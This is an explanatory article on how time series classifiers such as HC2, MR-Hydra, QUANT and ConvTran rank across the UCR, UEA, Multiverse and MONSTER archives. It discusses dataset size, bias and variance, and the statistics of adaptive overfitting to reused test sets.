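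By 2024, ROCKET ranked below two of the algorithms it had once outranked. Middlehurst and colleagues found mean accuracies on 112 datasets of 0.878 for TS-CHIEF, 0.874 for InceptionTime and 0.868 for ROCKET. But they averaged over 30 resamples, while the earlier ranking used mean ranks on the archive's own splits. The choice of measure matters because ROCKET won on more datasets than InceptionTime in the comparison by Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues.

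### The 30 datasets added in 2024

The 2024 bake off came closer to isolating the effect of new data because it kept the classifiers and the protocol the same. To guard against overfitting to the 112 UCR datasets, Middlehurst and colleagues ran the best classifier from each of eight categories on 30 more datasets, again with 30 resamples each.

Only 11 of the 30 datasets were completely new to the archive. They include temperature readings from a metal 3D printer, vibrations that a phone recorded in a moving car, and the changing brightness of stars. Another 15 were UCR datasets that earlier comparisons had left out. In 11 of these, the series had unequal lengths, and Middlehurst and colleagues padded the shorter ones with the series mean plus a little noise. In the other four, they deleted every case with missing values, which removed 5% to 15% of each dataset. The last four were regression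 problems, which they converted to classification by dividing the numerical target into classes by hand.

On the 112 established datasets, HC2 was significantly more accurate than every other classifier. On the 30 added datasets, the top clique was MR-Hydra, HC2, RDST, QUANT and FreshPRINCE. FreshPRINCE, which calculates a large set of summary features and passes them to a Rotation Forest, had been seventh of the eight classifiers in mean accuracy on the established datasets. On all 142 datasets together, HC2 and MR-Hydra formed a clique that was significantly better than the other six. HC2 still had the better average rank, 3.06 compared with 3.30 for MR-Hydra (calculated from the published breakdowns), but its lead over MR-Hydra was no longer significant.

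The table shows mean accuracies, with 1-NN DTW for comparison. The last two columns are averages of the scores that Middlehurst and colleagues list for each dataset.

| Classifier | 112 established datasets | 30 added datasets | 26 added datasets, without the converted regression problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC2 | 0.891 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| MR-Hydra | 0.884 | 0.833 | 0.819 |
| RDST | 0.876 | 0.823 | 0.811 |
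| H-InceptionTime | 0.874 | 0.783 | 0.779 |
| WEASEL 2.0 | 0.874 | 0.812 | 0.801 |
| QUANT | 0.867 | 0.810 | 0.802 |
| FreshPRINCE | 0.855 | 0.821 | 0.804 |
| Proximity Forest | 0.837 | 0.804 | 0.786 |
| 1-NN DTW | 0.756 | 0.710 | 0.680 |

On the 30 added datasets, MR-Hydra was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than HC2. More than 90% of that lead came from the four converted regression problems, where HC2 did worse than even 1-NN DTW every time. Without those four, the two classifiers were almost level. Dropping datasets after seeing the scores is a bad way to decide which classifier is better, as the FQT example showed, but it shows how few datasets the result depends on.

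The 11 completely new datasets are the best test of whether HC2's developers had fitted it to the archive. One of them, PhoneHeartbeatSound, is hard to use because the published table appears to list HC2's scores for three datasets in the wrong rows. (The mix-up would not affect the averages above.) HC2 beat MR-Hydra on six of the other ten and was 0.4 points more accurate on average across the ten. Ten datasets are too few for a firm conclusion, but there is no sign here that HC2 does worse than MR-Hydra on unfamiliar data.

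H-InceptionTime and FreshPRINCE changed places by a wider margin. H-InceptionTime was 1.9 points more accurate than FreshPRINCE on the established datasets but 3.7 points less accurate on the 30 added ones, where FreshPRINCE won 19. H-InceptionTime's accuracy varies widely. It was the best of the eight on three datasets of gestures made with a game controller, but it scored only 75.1% on the star data, where HC2 scored 96.7%. Across all 142 datasets, it still had a better average rank than FreshPRINCE.

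The gap between the leading classifiers and the old baseline hardly changed. MR-Hydra was 12.8 points more accurate than 1-NN DTW on the original 112 datasets and 12.3 points on the 30 added datasets, where it beat 1-NN DTW on 29. Its advantage over 1-NN DTW is therefore much better established than HC2's advantage over MR-Hydra, which was only 0.7 points on the original 112.

### What a lost lead can show

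The difference between HC2 and MR-Hydra was smaller on the added datasets. Middlehurst and colleagues suggest this may be because there were fewer of these datasets, because they were different in nature from the older ones, or because the design of the algorithms had some built-in bias toward the older ones.

The effect of having fewer datasets is easy to calculate for the sign test. Suppose one algorithm really does win on 65% of problems. With n datasets, the test finds a significant difference in its favour if it wins at least c of them, where c is the smallest number that gives a two-sided p-value below 5%. The chance of this, called the power of the test, is

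Power = Σ C(n, w) × 0.65ʷ × 0.35ⁿ⁻ʷ, summed from w = c to w = n

where C(n, w) is the number of ways to choose which w datasets the algorithm wins.

| Datasets | Wins needed | Chance of detecting the better algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 11 | 11% |
| 26 | 19 | 26% |
| 30 | 21 | 36% |
| 112 | 67 | 89% |
| 142 | 84 | 94% |

The sign test would usually detect the better algorithm with 112 datasets but would usually miss it with 30. An algorithm's lead could therefore be just as large on 30 new datasets and no longer be significant, so a loss of significance is weak evidence of overfitting. Middlehurst and colleagues used the Wilcoxon test, which is generally more powerful than the sign test, but they also applied Holm's correction to 28 pairs of classifiers, which lowers the power. Several of the 30 datasets also share a source with one or two others, so together they provide less evidence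 than 30 unrelated problems would.

HC2 and MR-Hydra also tied when tested on all 142 datasets together, and a small sample can't explain that tie because the test used more data than the one on 112. HC2's lead in mean accuracy fell from 0.7 points to about 0.2 when the 30 datasets were added, so MR-Hydra must have been more accurate on average on the new ones. HC2 beat MR-Hydra on 14 of the 30, or 13 if the misplaced scores are corrected. If its true win rate were 65%, the probability of winning so few would be at most 3%. Without the four converted problems, the probability of so few wins in the remaining 26 would be between 8% and 16%, which is not very surprising.

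The types of dataset added probably explain part of the change. HC2 does especially well on spectrographs, where its average rank is 2.38 and MR-Hydra's is 3.79. None of the 30 added datasets is a spectrograph, and two thirds are sensor or motion recordings. Across all the sensor datasets in the study, the average ranks are nearly equal, at 3.60 for HC2 and 3.54 for MR-Hydra. Middlehurst and colleagues also found that HC2 does worse than MR-Hydra when some classes are much more common than others. In at least two of the converted problems, many cases shared the lowest value of the original target, which the researchers made a separate class.

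The design of the algorithms may still be biased. To separate this bias from the effect of the domains, researchers would need many new datasets with the same mix of domains as the old archive. If HC2's lead shrank on those as well, differences in the nature of the data could not explain it.

### Multivariate rankings on 26 datasets

*The great multivariate time series classification bake off* (Ruiz, Flynn and colleagues, 2020) was the first large comparison on the UEA archive. It used only 26 datasets, all of those with series of equal length. Ruiz and colleagues found four classifiers that were significantly more accurate than DTW, and recommended ROCKET, which was at least ten times faster than the other three. They also warned that it is "dangerous to infer too much" from 26 arbitrarily collected problems.

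Ruiz and colleagues recount that Fawaz and colleagues had earlier compared nine neural network designs and found ResNet significantly better than the other eight on 85 univariate datasets. On 13 multivariate datasets, the fully convolutional network ranked slightly better than ResNet, and no differences were significant. When Fawaz and colleagues combined all 98 datasets, ResNet was significantly better again. The multivariate result alone provides almost no evidence about whether ResNet's advantage extends to data with several channels, because a sign test on 13 datasets has only an 11% chance of detecting an algorithm that wins 65% of the time.

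Later work on the UEA archive ran into the same limit. The published scores for HC2 and ConvTran on 25 of its datasets did not differ significantly under the sign test. The two tied on two datasets, and HC2 won 12 of the other 23, but either would have needed 17 wins for a significant result. Middlehurst and colleagues saw this as a reason to expand the archive, because 30 datasets might be too few to detect progress even if it had happened.

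### The Multiverse benchmark

The enlarged archive, Multiverse, came with published results for 17 classifiers, including one that always predicts the most common class. Each classifier was run once, without resampling, on the default train/test split of each of the 133 problems, using cleaned versions where values were missing or lengths differed. The results were meant as a starting point for future comparisons.

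Only 74 of the 133 datasets had results from all 17 classifiers. HC2 had the best mean rank on those 74. In pairwise tests among the top eight classifiers, HC2 was significantly better than MR-Hydra, Arsenal, ROCKET and QUANT, but not significantly better than RDST, FreshPRINCE or CIF (an earlier version of HC2's DrCIF module). None of the other pairs differed significantly. The 28 tests were not corrected for multiple comparisons, so one or two significant results could be due to chance.

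ROCKET was the recommended choice in 2020 and now ranks behind HC2, but the order did not reverse, because HC2 came after the 2020 comparison. That comparison included an earlier HIVE-COTE, which built separate classifiers for each channel. CIF was among the leaders on the original archive and is still not significantly worse than the leader on the larger one.

Some of the 74 datasets are almost no help in separating the algorithms. KINECAL-QSEC, which contains recordings of people standing still with their eyes closed, has 18 test cases. Fourteen of the 17 classifiers, including the one that always predicts the most common class, got exactly 17 cases right.

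The missing results matter more, because a mean rank needs a score from every classifier. One failure therefore removes a dataset from the ranking for all 17. For instance, 1-NN DTW produced no score on InnerSpeech, a dataset of brain recordings, so HC2's result on that dataset doesn't count toward the ranking. Middlehurst and colleagues gave each run up to three days on a single processor, then repeated failed runs with more memory and processing power. Most failures came from running out of time or memory.

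HC2 produced no result on at least 20 datasets that QUANT finished. One was FordChallenge, which has 29,003 training cases. QUANT scored 93.4% on it, the highest accuracy of any classifier that finished. When such datasets are left out, a slow algorithm's failures don't count against it. Suppose HC2 beats QUANT on 45 of the 74 datasets and fails on 20 others that QUANT completes. If the failures are ignored, HC2 wins 45 to 29, but if they count as losses, QUANT wins 49 to 45. Ignoring them might be reasonable for someone with a large computing cluster, but not for someone with a laptop. HC2's first place therefore applies only to datasets that all 17 classifiers could handle within the limits.

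Multiverse-core, the smaller selection for everyday work, shows how the choice of domains affects the ranking. Middlehurst and colleagues first removed 22 datasets that would take up more than 0.5 gigabytes of memory at four bytes per value. For example, the equal-length version of InsectWingbeat has 50,000 series with 200 channels and 20 time points, or 200 million values, which take up 0.8 gigabytes. They then removed 33 of the 39 datasets from a collection of rehabilitation exercises, five datasets that seemed to contain no useful information about the classes, and seven more brain and motion datasets, mostly because they resembled others, which left 66 datasets.

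Only five classifiers, not including HC2, finished all 66 datasets, but all 17 finished 42 of them. These 42 are also among the 74 in the larger ranking, so the two rankings use the same scores and differ only in which datasets they include. The main difference is that the smaller ranking leaves out most of the rehabilitation exercises. Most algorithms kept similar positions, but those that use intervals, alone or with other features, ranked slightly higher on the 42 datasets.

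Middlehurst and colleagues benchmarked only classifiers available in aeon, an open-source software package for time series, and ConvTran was not among the 17. Results on the larger archive therefore do not yet show whether ConvTran or HC2 is better.

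## Whether rankings change on larger datasets

Of the 30 datasets that Middlehurst and colleagues added for the 2024 bake off, 27 have fewer than 1,000 training cases. Dempster, Foumani and colleagues (2025), in *Monash Scalable Time Series Evaluation Repository*, argue that the methods that perform best on small datasets may not perform best on large ones. They built MONSTER, an archive of large datasets, to complement the UCR and UEA archives.

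### Bias, variance and small training sets

Across 142 commonly used univariate datasets, the median training set has only 217 cases. With so few cases, much of a classifier's error comes from variance, so methods that reduce variance do well on an archive of small datasets. Variance shrinks as training sets grow, so a method that ranks highly because it reduces variance may lose its advantage on larger datasets.

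Bias and variance describe how an algorithm behaves over all the training sets of a given size that it might have received. Bias is the difference between its average prediction and the right answer. Variance measures how much its predictions change from one training set to another. If an algorithm predicts a number f̂(x) and the true average is f(x), its expected squared error is

E[(y − f̂(x))²] = σ² + (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + E[(f̂(x) − E[f̂(x)])²]

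The first term is noise that no algorithm can remove, the second is the squared bias and the third is the variance.

Suppose the right answer is 10. A simple method trained on three different samples predicts 7, 8 and 9, and a flexible one predicts 6, 10 and 14. The simple method has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 0.7, which add up to an average squared error of 4.7. The flexible method has no bias but a variance of 10.7, so it does worse. If four times as much data cuts both variances to a quarter, the errors become 4.2 and 2.7, and the flexible method does better. Classification error isn't a simple sum of squared bias and variance, but a similar trade-off usually applies.

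Dempster and colleagues illustrate this with S2Agri-10pc-17, a dataset of satellite observations of French farmland. Each case is one pixel, observed 24 times in ten spectral bands, and the task is to assign it one of 17 land-cover classes. They trained two small neural networks on increasing amounts of the data. One had a single layer of 100 fixed random kernels, and the other had two layers of 100 learned kernels. The network with random kernels made fewer errors than the other when data was scarce but more when it was plentiful.

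They caution that such curves also depend on how well each model's assumptions suit the task. Two networks built for a demonstration on one dataset can show that curves could cross, but not that the curves of the archive's leading methods do.

Dempster and colleagues argue that the archives reward low variance, citing as evidence that almost all the leading methods reduce it in some way. HC2, InceptionTime and Proximity Forest combine many models, while RDST and WEASEL 2.0 penalise large coefficients. But methods that succeed on large datasets often do the same things, so this is weak evidence that these methods lead because the archives' datasets are small. The categories of low-bias and low-variance methods also overlap. Dempster and colleagues describe large neural networks as low-bias models, yet also list them among methods that reduce variance by having far more parameters than they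 need.

### The MONSTER archive

MONSTER has 29 datasets, 10 univariate and 19 multivariate. The smallest, UCIActivity, contains 10,299 smartphone recordings of people doing activities such as walking and sitting. The largest, S2Agri, has 59,268,823 pixels. Other datasets contain whale calls, insect wingbeats, brain recordings, seismograms and hourly traffic counts.

The curators divided every dataset into five fixed folds. Researchers train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has served as the test set. For some datasets, the curators assigned cases to folds at random. For others, they kept related cases together, so that the same person, farm parcel or network of seismic detectors never appears in both training and test data. They couldn't do this for LakeIce, a set of radar observations of frozen lakes, and every method they tried had a very low error on it.

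Some of the 29 datasets come from the same source. S2Agri appears four times, in full and reduced versions with two sets of labels each. One collection of spoken digits appears at two sampling rates, and one set of brain recordings appears with two sets of labels.

### Which methods led

Dempster and colleagues tested seven methods. Four of them, ConvTran, H-InceptionTime, TempCNN and FCN, are neural networks, and TempCNN was designed for satellite data. Extremely randomised trees (ET), an ensemble of decision trees applied to the raw values, was a simple baseline. Training times are totals for one fold of each dataset.

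| Method | Mean error | Training time | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUANT | 0.1880 | 20 hours | CPU |
| ConvTran | 0.1954 | 5 days 6 hours | GPU |
| H-InceptionTime | 0.1970 | 6 days 6 hours | GPU |
| Hydra | 0.2265 | 48 minutes | GPU |
| TempCNN | 0.2527 | 2 days 9 hours | GPU |
| ET | 0.2741 | 5 hours | CPU |
| FCN | 0.2881 | 2 days 12 hours | GPU |

On the 29 MONSTER datasets, QUANT had the lowest mean error, but ConvTran beat it on 16 and H-InceptionTime beat it on 17. Neither difference was significant, so none of the three was a clear winner.

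Three of these methods also have results on the 112 UCR datasets, where Middlehurst and colleagues found mean errors of 0.126 for H-InceptionTime, 0.130 for Hydra and 0.133 for QUANT. On MONSTER, QUANT moves from third to first and Hydra from second to third. The clearest change is between Hydra and H-InceptionTime. They were almost level on UCR, but H-InceptionTime beat Hydra on 24 of the 29 MONSTER datasets, a difference that remains significant after Holm's correction.

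This fits the argument, since Hydra uses fixed random kernels and a linear classifier, whereas H-InceptionTime learns most of its kernels. But the UCR datasets are univariate and most of MONSTER's are multivariate, so the archives differ in more than size. The people who ran the comparison also invented Hydra, QUANT and ConvTran, much as the organisers of the 2017 bake off invented COTE.

HC2 and MR-Hydra, the leaders on UCR, were not among the seven, so the results can't show whether either would lose its lead. Maniar (2025) notes in *The Meta-Learning Gap* that HC2 needed 340 hours to train on the 112 UCR datasets and is impractical for data as large as MONSTER's.

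Maniar tried an ensemble that needs less computation, combining Hydra and QUANT on ten MONSTER datasets. The best version had a mean accuracy of 0.836, compared with 0.829 for whichever of the two methods did better on each dataset. It beat the better method on seven datasets, but by less than 0.1 percentage points on three of them. A perfect combination, correct whenever either method was, would have gained 4.7 points. On UCR, HC2 is 2.5 points more accurate than its best module. Ensembles may help less when more data has already reduced the variance, but HC2 combines four methods rather than two, so the comparison is only suggestive.

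### Training-set size within the UCR archive

Middlehurst and colleagues divided their 142 UCR datasets into four groups by number of training cases and calculated the mean ranks of eight classifiers, including HC2 and MR-Hydra, in each group.

| Classifier | 1–99 cases (42 datasets) | 100–299 (32) | 300–699 (47) | 700 or more (21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC2 | 2.70 | 2.81 | 3.26 | 3.71 |
| MR-Hydra | 3.68 | 3.39 | 3.17 | 2.67 |
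| H-InceptionTime | 5.20 | 4.20 | 4.32 | 3.86 |
| QUANT | 4.58 | 4.80 | 4.50 | 4.14 |
| RDST | 4.33 | 3.45 | 4.79 | 4.79 |
| FreshPRINCE | 5.48 | 6.28 | 5.15 | 4.62 |
| WEASEL 2.0 | 4.35 | 4.81 | 4.86 | 5.43 |
| Proximity Forest | 5.68 | 6.25 | 5.96 | 6.79 |

HC2 leads MR-Hydra by almost a full rank on the smallest datasets and trails it by about as much on the largest. H-InceptionTime moves from sixth place to third. Middlehurst and colleagues suggest that small datasets may be one reason no deep network has dominated time series classification. They think the main reason is that time series problems lack the common structure that images or language have.

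But the groups are small. With eight classifiers and 21 datasets, a difference between two mean ranks must be about 2.3 to be significant under the Nemenyi test. HC2 and MR-Hydra differ by only 1.04. The 300–699 group also includes three of the four converted regression problems, on which HC2 did worse than even 1-NN DTW. Those three could have worsened HC2's mean rank by up to 0.3, which is enough to account for MR-Hydra's narrow lead in that group, but they can't explain its lead in the largest group.

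Even if the pattern is real, it only partly fits Dempster and colleagues' argument. They would expect H-InceptionTime to rise because it is a deep network. MR-Hydra's rise is harder to explain, because MR-Hydra feeds random features to a regularised linear classifier, their standard example of a low-variance method. A linear classifier with tens of thousands of features can still represent complicated boundaries and may need many cases to use those features well, so calling a method "low variance" doesn't settle how it will respond to more data.

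### Changing only the amount of data

Datasets of different sizes usually differ in other ways too, so a cleaner test is to train the same methods on different amounts of one dataset. *Big Models, Small Gains* (Jain, Kar and colleagues, 2026) did this for six MONSTER datasets, using 1%, 10% and all of the training labels. The table gives percentage accuracies for two of these datasets.

| Dataset | Labels used | MiniROCKET | MultiROCKET | Hydra | QUANT |
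|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsectSound | 1% | 59.9 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 63.5 |
| InsectSound | 10% | 73.6 | 74.0 | 75.5 | 72.7 |
| InsectSound | 100% | 79.7 | 80.7 | 80.8 | 77.6 |
| FordChallenge | 1% | 80.6 | 79.4 | 69.0 | 84.8 |
| FordChallenge | 10% | 86.7 | 85.7 | 76.4 | 90.1 |
| FordChallenge | 100% | 88.5 | 88.2 | 80.0 | 93.2 |

On InsectSound, QUANT ranks first of the four methods with 400 labelled series and last with 40,000, so the best method for a given task can depend on the amount of data. On FordChallenge, the order is the same at every size. QUANT also ranks first at every size on the LenDB seismograms and last at every size on UCIActivity.

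These results suggest that the tasks themselves could also explain Hydra's poor average on MONSTER. On FordChallenge, Hydra is 15.8 points behind QUANT with 1% of the labels and 13.2 points behind with all of them. More data didn't cause that gap, so something about the task must suit QUANT better.

The three methods that use random kernels could set up those kernels using all the training series, without their labels, even when the classifier was trained on only 1% of the labels. Someone with only 400 series would not have that advantage, so the experiment is a slightly imperfect test of how these methods perform on small datasets.

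Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether large pretrained networks would do better. They took two networks that other researchers had trained to forecast time series, Reverso and Chronos-Bolt, and used their internal outputs as features without retraining them. In 15 of 17 combinations of dataset and label share, the better network was reliably less accurate than the best of the four ordinary methods, and the other two were ties. On UCIActivity the gap narrowed from 16.9 points to 1.9 as labels increased, but on InsectSound it widened from 3.9 to 7.2. Because the networks were not retrained, the results provide little evidence about large networks trained from scratch on large datasets.

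### State space models on both archives

Saadatmand, Webb and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple State Space Model Excels at Multivariate Time Series Classification*, ran the same neural networks on MONSTER and UEA. They were mainly interested in state space models, which read a series while updating a hidden state h:

hₖ = Āhₖ₋₁ + B̄xₖ

yₖ = Chₖ

Here xₖ is the input at step k and yₖ is the output. Ā controls how quickly an input's effect on the state fades. After ten steps, about 35% of the effect remains in a component of the state with Ā = 0.9, and about 0.1% in one with Ā = 0.5. In the S4D model, each component evolves separately under a rule that stays the same at every step, whereas in the newer Mamba models the rule changes with the input. Saadatmand and colleagues made MS4 by adding layers to S4D that combine the channels, then made MS4N by adding a step that keeps the values on a steady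 scale.

The table compares mean errors on the 29 MONSTER and 30 UEA datasets. Some MONSTER figures are calculated from the published averages for each domain.

| Network | Type | MONSTER | UEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS4N | State space | 0.187 | 0.283 |
| MS4 | State space | 0.191 | 0.291 |
| ConvTran | Convolution and transformer | 0.195 | 0.287 |
| Mamba2 | State space | 0.214 | 0.312 |
| Informer | Transformer | 0.215 | 0.291 |
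| GRU | Recurrent | 0.223 | 0.344 |
| H-Inception | Convolutional | 0.227 | 0.299 |
| FCN | Convolutional | 0.326 | 0.318 |

The rankings on MONSTER and UEA are similar, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.84 across all 12 networks in the study. ConvTran has the best mean rank on both archives, even though MONSTER's datasets are much larger, and is followed by MS4N and QUANT. Their mean ranks are 4.28, 5.00 and 5.34 on MONSTER, and 3.83, 4.20 and 4.80 on UEA. The comparison doesn't include HC2 or MR-Hydra, so it doesn't test the argument on the methods that the argument most concerns.

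The gaps between the leading methods are also tiny. MS4N has the lowest mean error on MONSTER, with QUANT 0.08 percentage points behind. H-Inception's error is three percentage points higher than the figure Dempster and colleagues report for H-InceptionTime, possibly because one study trained a single network and the other an ensemble of five. Differences in how researchers set up a method can affect its error more than the choice between the leading methods does.

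ConvTran has a better mean rank than QUANT but a higher mean error, and without one dataset, LenDB, it would have the lower mean error. LenDB has two classes of nearly equal size, so ConvTran's error of 48.8% is about the same as guessing, while QUANT's is about 6%. ConvTran may have failed because LenDB's values are so small, rather than because of bias or variance. Jain and colleagues multiplied the values by a million, partly because one of their networks couldn't handle such small ranges.

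The ranking on S2Agri changes with dataset size in the way the argument implies, but the smaller version is a poor basis for a general rule. On the 17-class version with a tenth of the parcels, QUANT has an error of 27.1% and Informer 37.2%. On the full version, QUANT has 5.4% and Informer 3.5%, so the more flexible network overtakes QUANT when the data grows tenfold. However, eight of the 12 networks have errors between 40% and 41% on the smaller version, with either 17 or 34 classes. Such uniform scores suggest that these networks mostly predicted the most common class, which would be a failure of training rather than a sign of high variance. Another reason for caution is that Dempster and colleagues drew their crossing curves on this same smaller version.

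### Small problems and mixed averages

Many problems will never have large training sets. A hospital may have recordings from only a few dozen patients with a rare condition, and may need an expert to label each one. For such problems, the method that performs best on small datasets is the right choice. Middlehurst and colleagues recommend HC2 for smaller training sets and MR-Hydra for larger ones, which is more useful than a single ranking for all sizes.

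Some of MONSTER's datasets also contain less independent data than their sizes suggest. CrowdSourced's 12,289 brain recordings come from only 13 people. Dempster and colleagues cut each person's recording into windows of 256 time points, starting a new window every 32 points, so neighbouring windows share seven eighths of their data. More windows from the same 13 people would add little information about how other people's brains differ. Even with all the training labels, the accuracies Jain and colleagues report for the four ordinary methods on CrowdSourced have 95% intervals of at least ten points in either direction. The smaller S2Agri's 5.9 million pixels come from about 19,000 parcels of land, and pixels in the same field tend to look alike.

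Averaging results over unlike domains is a problem at any dataset size. Three domains in MONSTER have seven datasets each, and a different method has the best mean rank in each domain.

| Domain | ConvTran | MS4N | QUANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 3.71 | 2.29 | 7.57 |
| Satellite | 2.86 | 8.43 | 5.71 |
| Human activity | 4.00 | 4.86 | 3.14 |

Someone who wants to identify whale calls should look at the first row rather than the overall average, which would change if the curators added more satellite data. Dempster and colleagues make the same point and predict that results within a domain will come to matter more than averages across all domains. But seven datasets per domain are too few for a reliable ranking, especially since four of the satellite datasets are versions of S2Agri.

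### The cost of running large archives

Dempster and colleagues also predict that only some existing methods will be practical on large datasets. The evidence for this is much better than the evidence that different methods will be the most accurate. In the Multiverse tests, HC2 did not finish FordChallenge, one of MONSTER's smaller datasets. Middlehurst and colleagues reported in 2024 that they were assembling a set of larger problems and couldn't train any of their classifiers on them within reasonable time or memory.

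A large archive therefore selects for speed as well as accuracy. Dempster and colleagues cite Sara Hooker's idea of the "hardware lottery", in which a method succeeds because it suits the available computers rather than because it is the better idea. Their own tests limited training to about 24 hours per fold, or one pass through the data if that took longer. A network that needed more time would look less accurate than it could be. The results are useful to someone with a similar time limit, but they don't show which method learns best from large datasets.

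The computation required also limits who can take part. Training H-InceptionTime on all five folds of every dataset took about a month on GPUs with at least 48 gigabytes of memory. Jain and colleagues worked on one machine with an 8-gigabyte GPU. They used six datasets, cut the training data for LenDB to 100,000 series, and couldn't run the pretrained networks on all of FordChallenge. Maniar had access to a university computing cluster but still used only ten datasets, chosen because both methods had completed the preliminary analysis on them.

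Such choices are reasonable, but they bring back the selective testing that the UCR maintainers tried to prevent. If each group tests only on the datasets it has the resources to use, the groups' averages won't be comparable.

Researchers could test slow methods on samples instead. The 1% samples that Jain and colleagues drew have between 78 and 1,220 labelled series, similar in size to the UCR training sets that HC2 already handles. Running HC2, MR-Hydra and H-InceptionTime on samples of increasing size from the same datasets would show whether HC2's lead shrinks as data grows, and would take a fraction of the computing time needed to run the whole archive.

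## Overfitting to a fixed set of datasets

Researchers evaluated their ideas for HIVE-COTE, ROCKET and competing algorithms on the same UCR datasets, about two thirds of which have been public for more than a decade. An algorithm that scores well on them may be good at classifying time series in general, or it may suit only these cases and problems. Researchers call the second possibility overfitting, but they use the word for several different things, each of which requires different data to detect.

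### Four kinds of overfitting

In test-set tuning, a researcher tries several settings within a single project and reports the one with the best test score. Community reuse happens across many projects, as teams build on methods that did well on the shared test cases. The test cases then gradually influence the designs, even if no team tunes on them directly. Statisticians call both adaptive overfitting because later choices depend on earlier scores.

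Researchers can overfit to an archive's selection of datasets, not just to the individual cases within them. A method might outperform other methods on every problem in the archive, even on new recordings, but do no better than them on problems outside it. Pretraining contamination is a separate problem, which affects models that learn from a large collection of data before being applied to a particular task. If that collection includes the archive, the model has already seen some of the data used to test it.

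| Kind | What the algorithm fits | New data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Test-set tuning | One dataset's test cases, through the settings in one paper | New cases from the same source, scored once after the settings are final |
| Community reuse | The same test cases, through many papers | New cases from the same source, scored for both old and recent algorithms |
| Fitting to the sample of problems | The archive's selection of problems | New problems, chosen without looking at any algorithm's scores |
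| Pretraining contamination | Data in the pretraining collection | Cases, and ideally whole problems, that became public only after pretraining |

Resampling provides none of these data. A resample of BeetleFly divides the same 40 series differently, and on average half of its test cases come from the original test set. If a researcher chose settings that happened to suit the original test cases, resampling might reduce the advantage, but it can't show how the settings would do on unused series. Picking the best settings again on every resample inflates all 30 scores. Resampling also adds no new problems, and it can't remove an archive's data from a model already trained on them.

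### How luck grows with the number of classifiers

The simplest case is a set of classifiers that researchers fix before anyone sees the test data. For one classifier and n independent test cases, Hoeffding's inequality says that the score differs from the expected accuracy by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2nε²). With k classifiers, the probability that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most k times as large, as Blum and Hardt (2015) explain in *The Ladder*. Setting 2k·exp(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the usual form of the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, no score is off by more than

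ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

The table gives this bound at δ = 0.05 for two UCR datasets, Beef with 30 test cases and StarLightCurves with 8,236.

| Classifiers | Beef | StarLightCurves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.025 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.54 | 0.033 |

The number of classifiers, k, matters much less than the number of test cases because k appears inside a logarithm. On StarLightCurves, researchers could test a million classifiers and still trust every score to within about three percentage points. Beef has too few test cases to guarantee that accuracy for even one classifier.

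The bound describes a worst case, so typical errors are smaller. If 1,000 people each guess the classes of 100 two-class test cases by flipping a coin, each person expects to get 50 right, with a standard deviation of five. The best of the 1,000 will get about 66 right, which looks like skill to anyone who sees only that score. On 100 new cases, that person would still expect to get 50 right. The error is therefore about 16 points, while the bound here is 23.

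### Choices that depend on earlier scores

The guarantee fails when researchers use earlier scores to construct the next classifier. Blum and Hardt show this with an attack that requires no knowledge of the task. The attack selects the coin-flippers who scored above 50%, about 460 of them, and takes their majority vote on each test case. Their average score is only about 54%, but each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on these cases, and voting combines these small advantages. The majority will be right on about 97 of the 100 test cases, but on only half of new cases.

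This took only one more classifier than before, but its error is 47 points, twice what the bound allows. The bound doesn't apply because nobody could have written down the final vote in advance, since different scores would have selected different voters. k would have to count every vote the researcher might have submitted, not just the 1,001 classifiers that were scored. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this problem the "garden of the forking paths", as Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) notes.

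In the worst case, the error with two classes grows in proportion to √(k/n) rather than √(ln k/n). More classes make the attack harder. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proved that with m classes the worst error grows roughly as √(k/(mn)), as long as k is not too large.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what a leaderboard reveals. It publishes a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by more than a set margin, and it rounds that score to a multiple of the margin. Suppose the margin is one percentage point and the best error is 30%. Someone who submits a model with an error of 29.5% learns only that the best is still 30%, while a model with an error of 28.2% changes the published best to 28%. An attacker who submits 1,000 random guesses would on average see no more than seven or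 eight new records, and so would have very few guesses to combine in a vote.

Blum and Hardt proved that, however participants choose their submissions, the gap between the Ladder's published best error and the true best is at most proportional to (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test labels. They also simulated the voting attack with 4,000 labels behind the leaderboard. An ordinary leaderboard with nearly exact scores became badly biased, while the Ladder's error was no larger than expected from random guesses. When they reran a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 scored submissions, the Ladder barely changed the top ten.

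The Ladder's protection is weak for small test sets. With 1,000 submissions, Blum and Hardt's exact formula gives, at best, a guarantee of about 17 percentage points on StarLightCurves and none on Beef. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when there are few cases.

The UCR archive can't use the Ladder because its test labels are public. But Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who check only whether a new method clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder voluntarily. This could explain why reusing a test set often does little harm.

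That explanation is less convincing for an archive that reports a separate score for every dataset. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied leaderboards where users choose how to weight several criteria, so many submissions can each be "best" under some weighting. They proved that the test set needed for reliable scores grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the √k size needed to answer k arbitrary adaptive questions. This happens when the number of criteria is only proportional to ln k.

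Allouah and Duchi then attacked four language model benchmarks with five to ten tasks each. In one version, the attacker saw a submission's task scores only if no earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one. In the other, the attacker saw only new records in the average score. The attacker's final model came first on the reused test data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials with task scores, and in 49% with the average alone. Real researchers aren't trying to fool the benchmark, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem occurs in ordinary work. Still, a UCR results table gives researchers separate scores on more than a hundred datasets.

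### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

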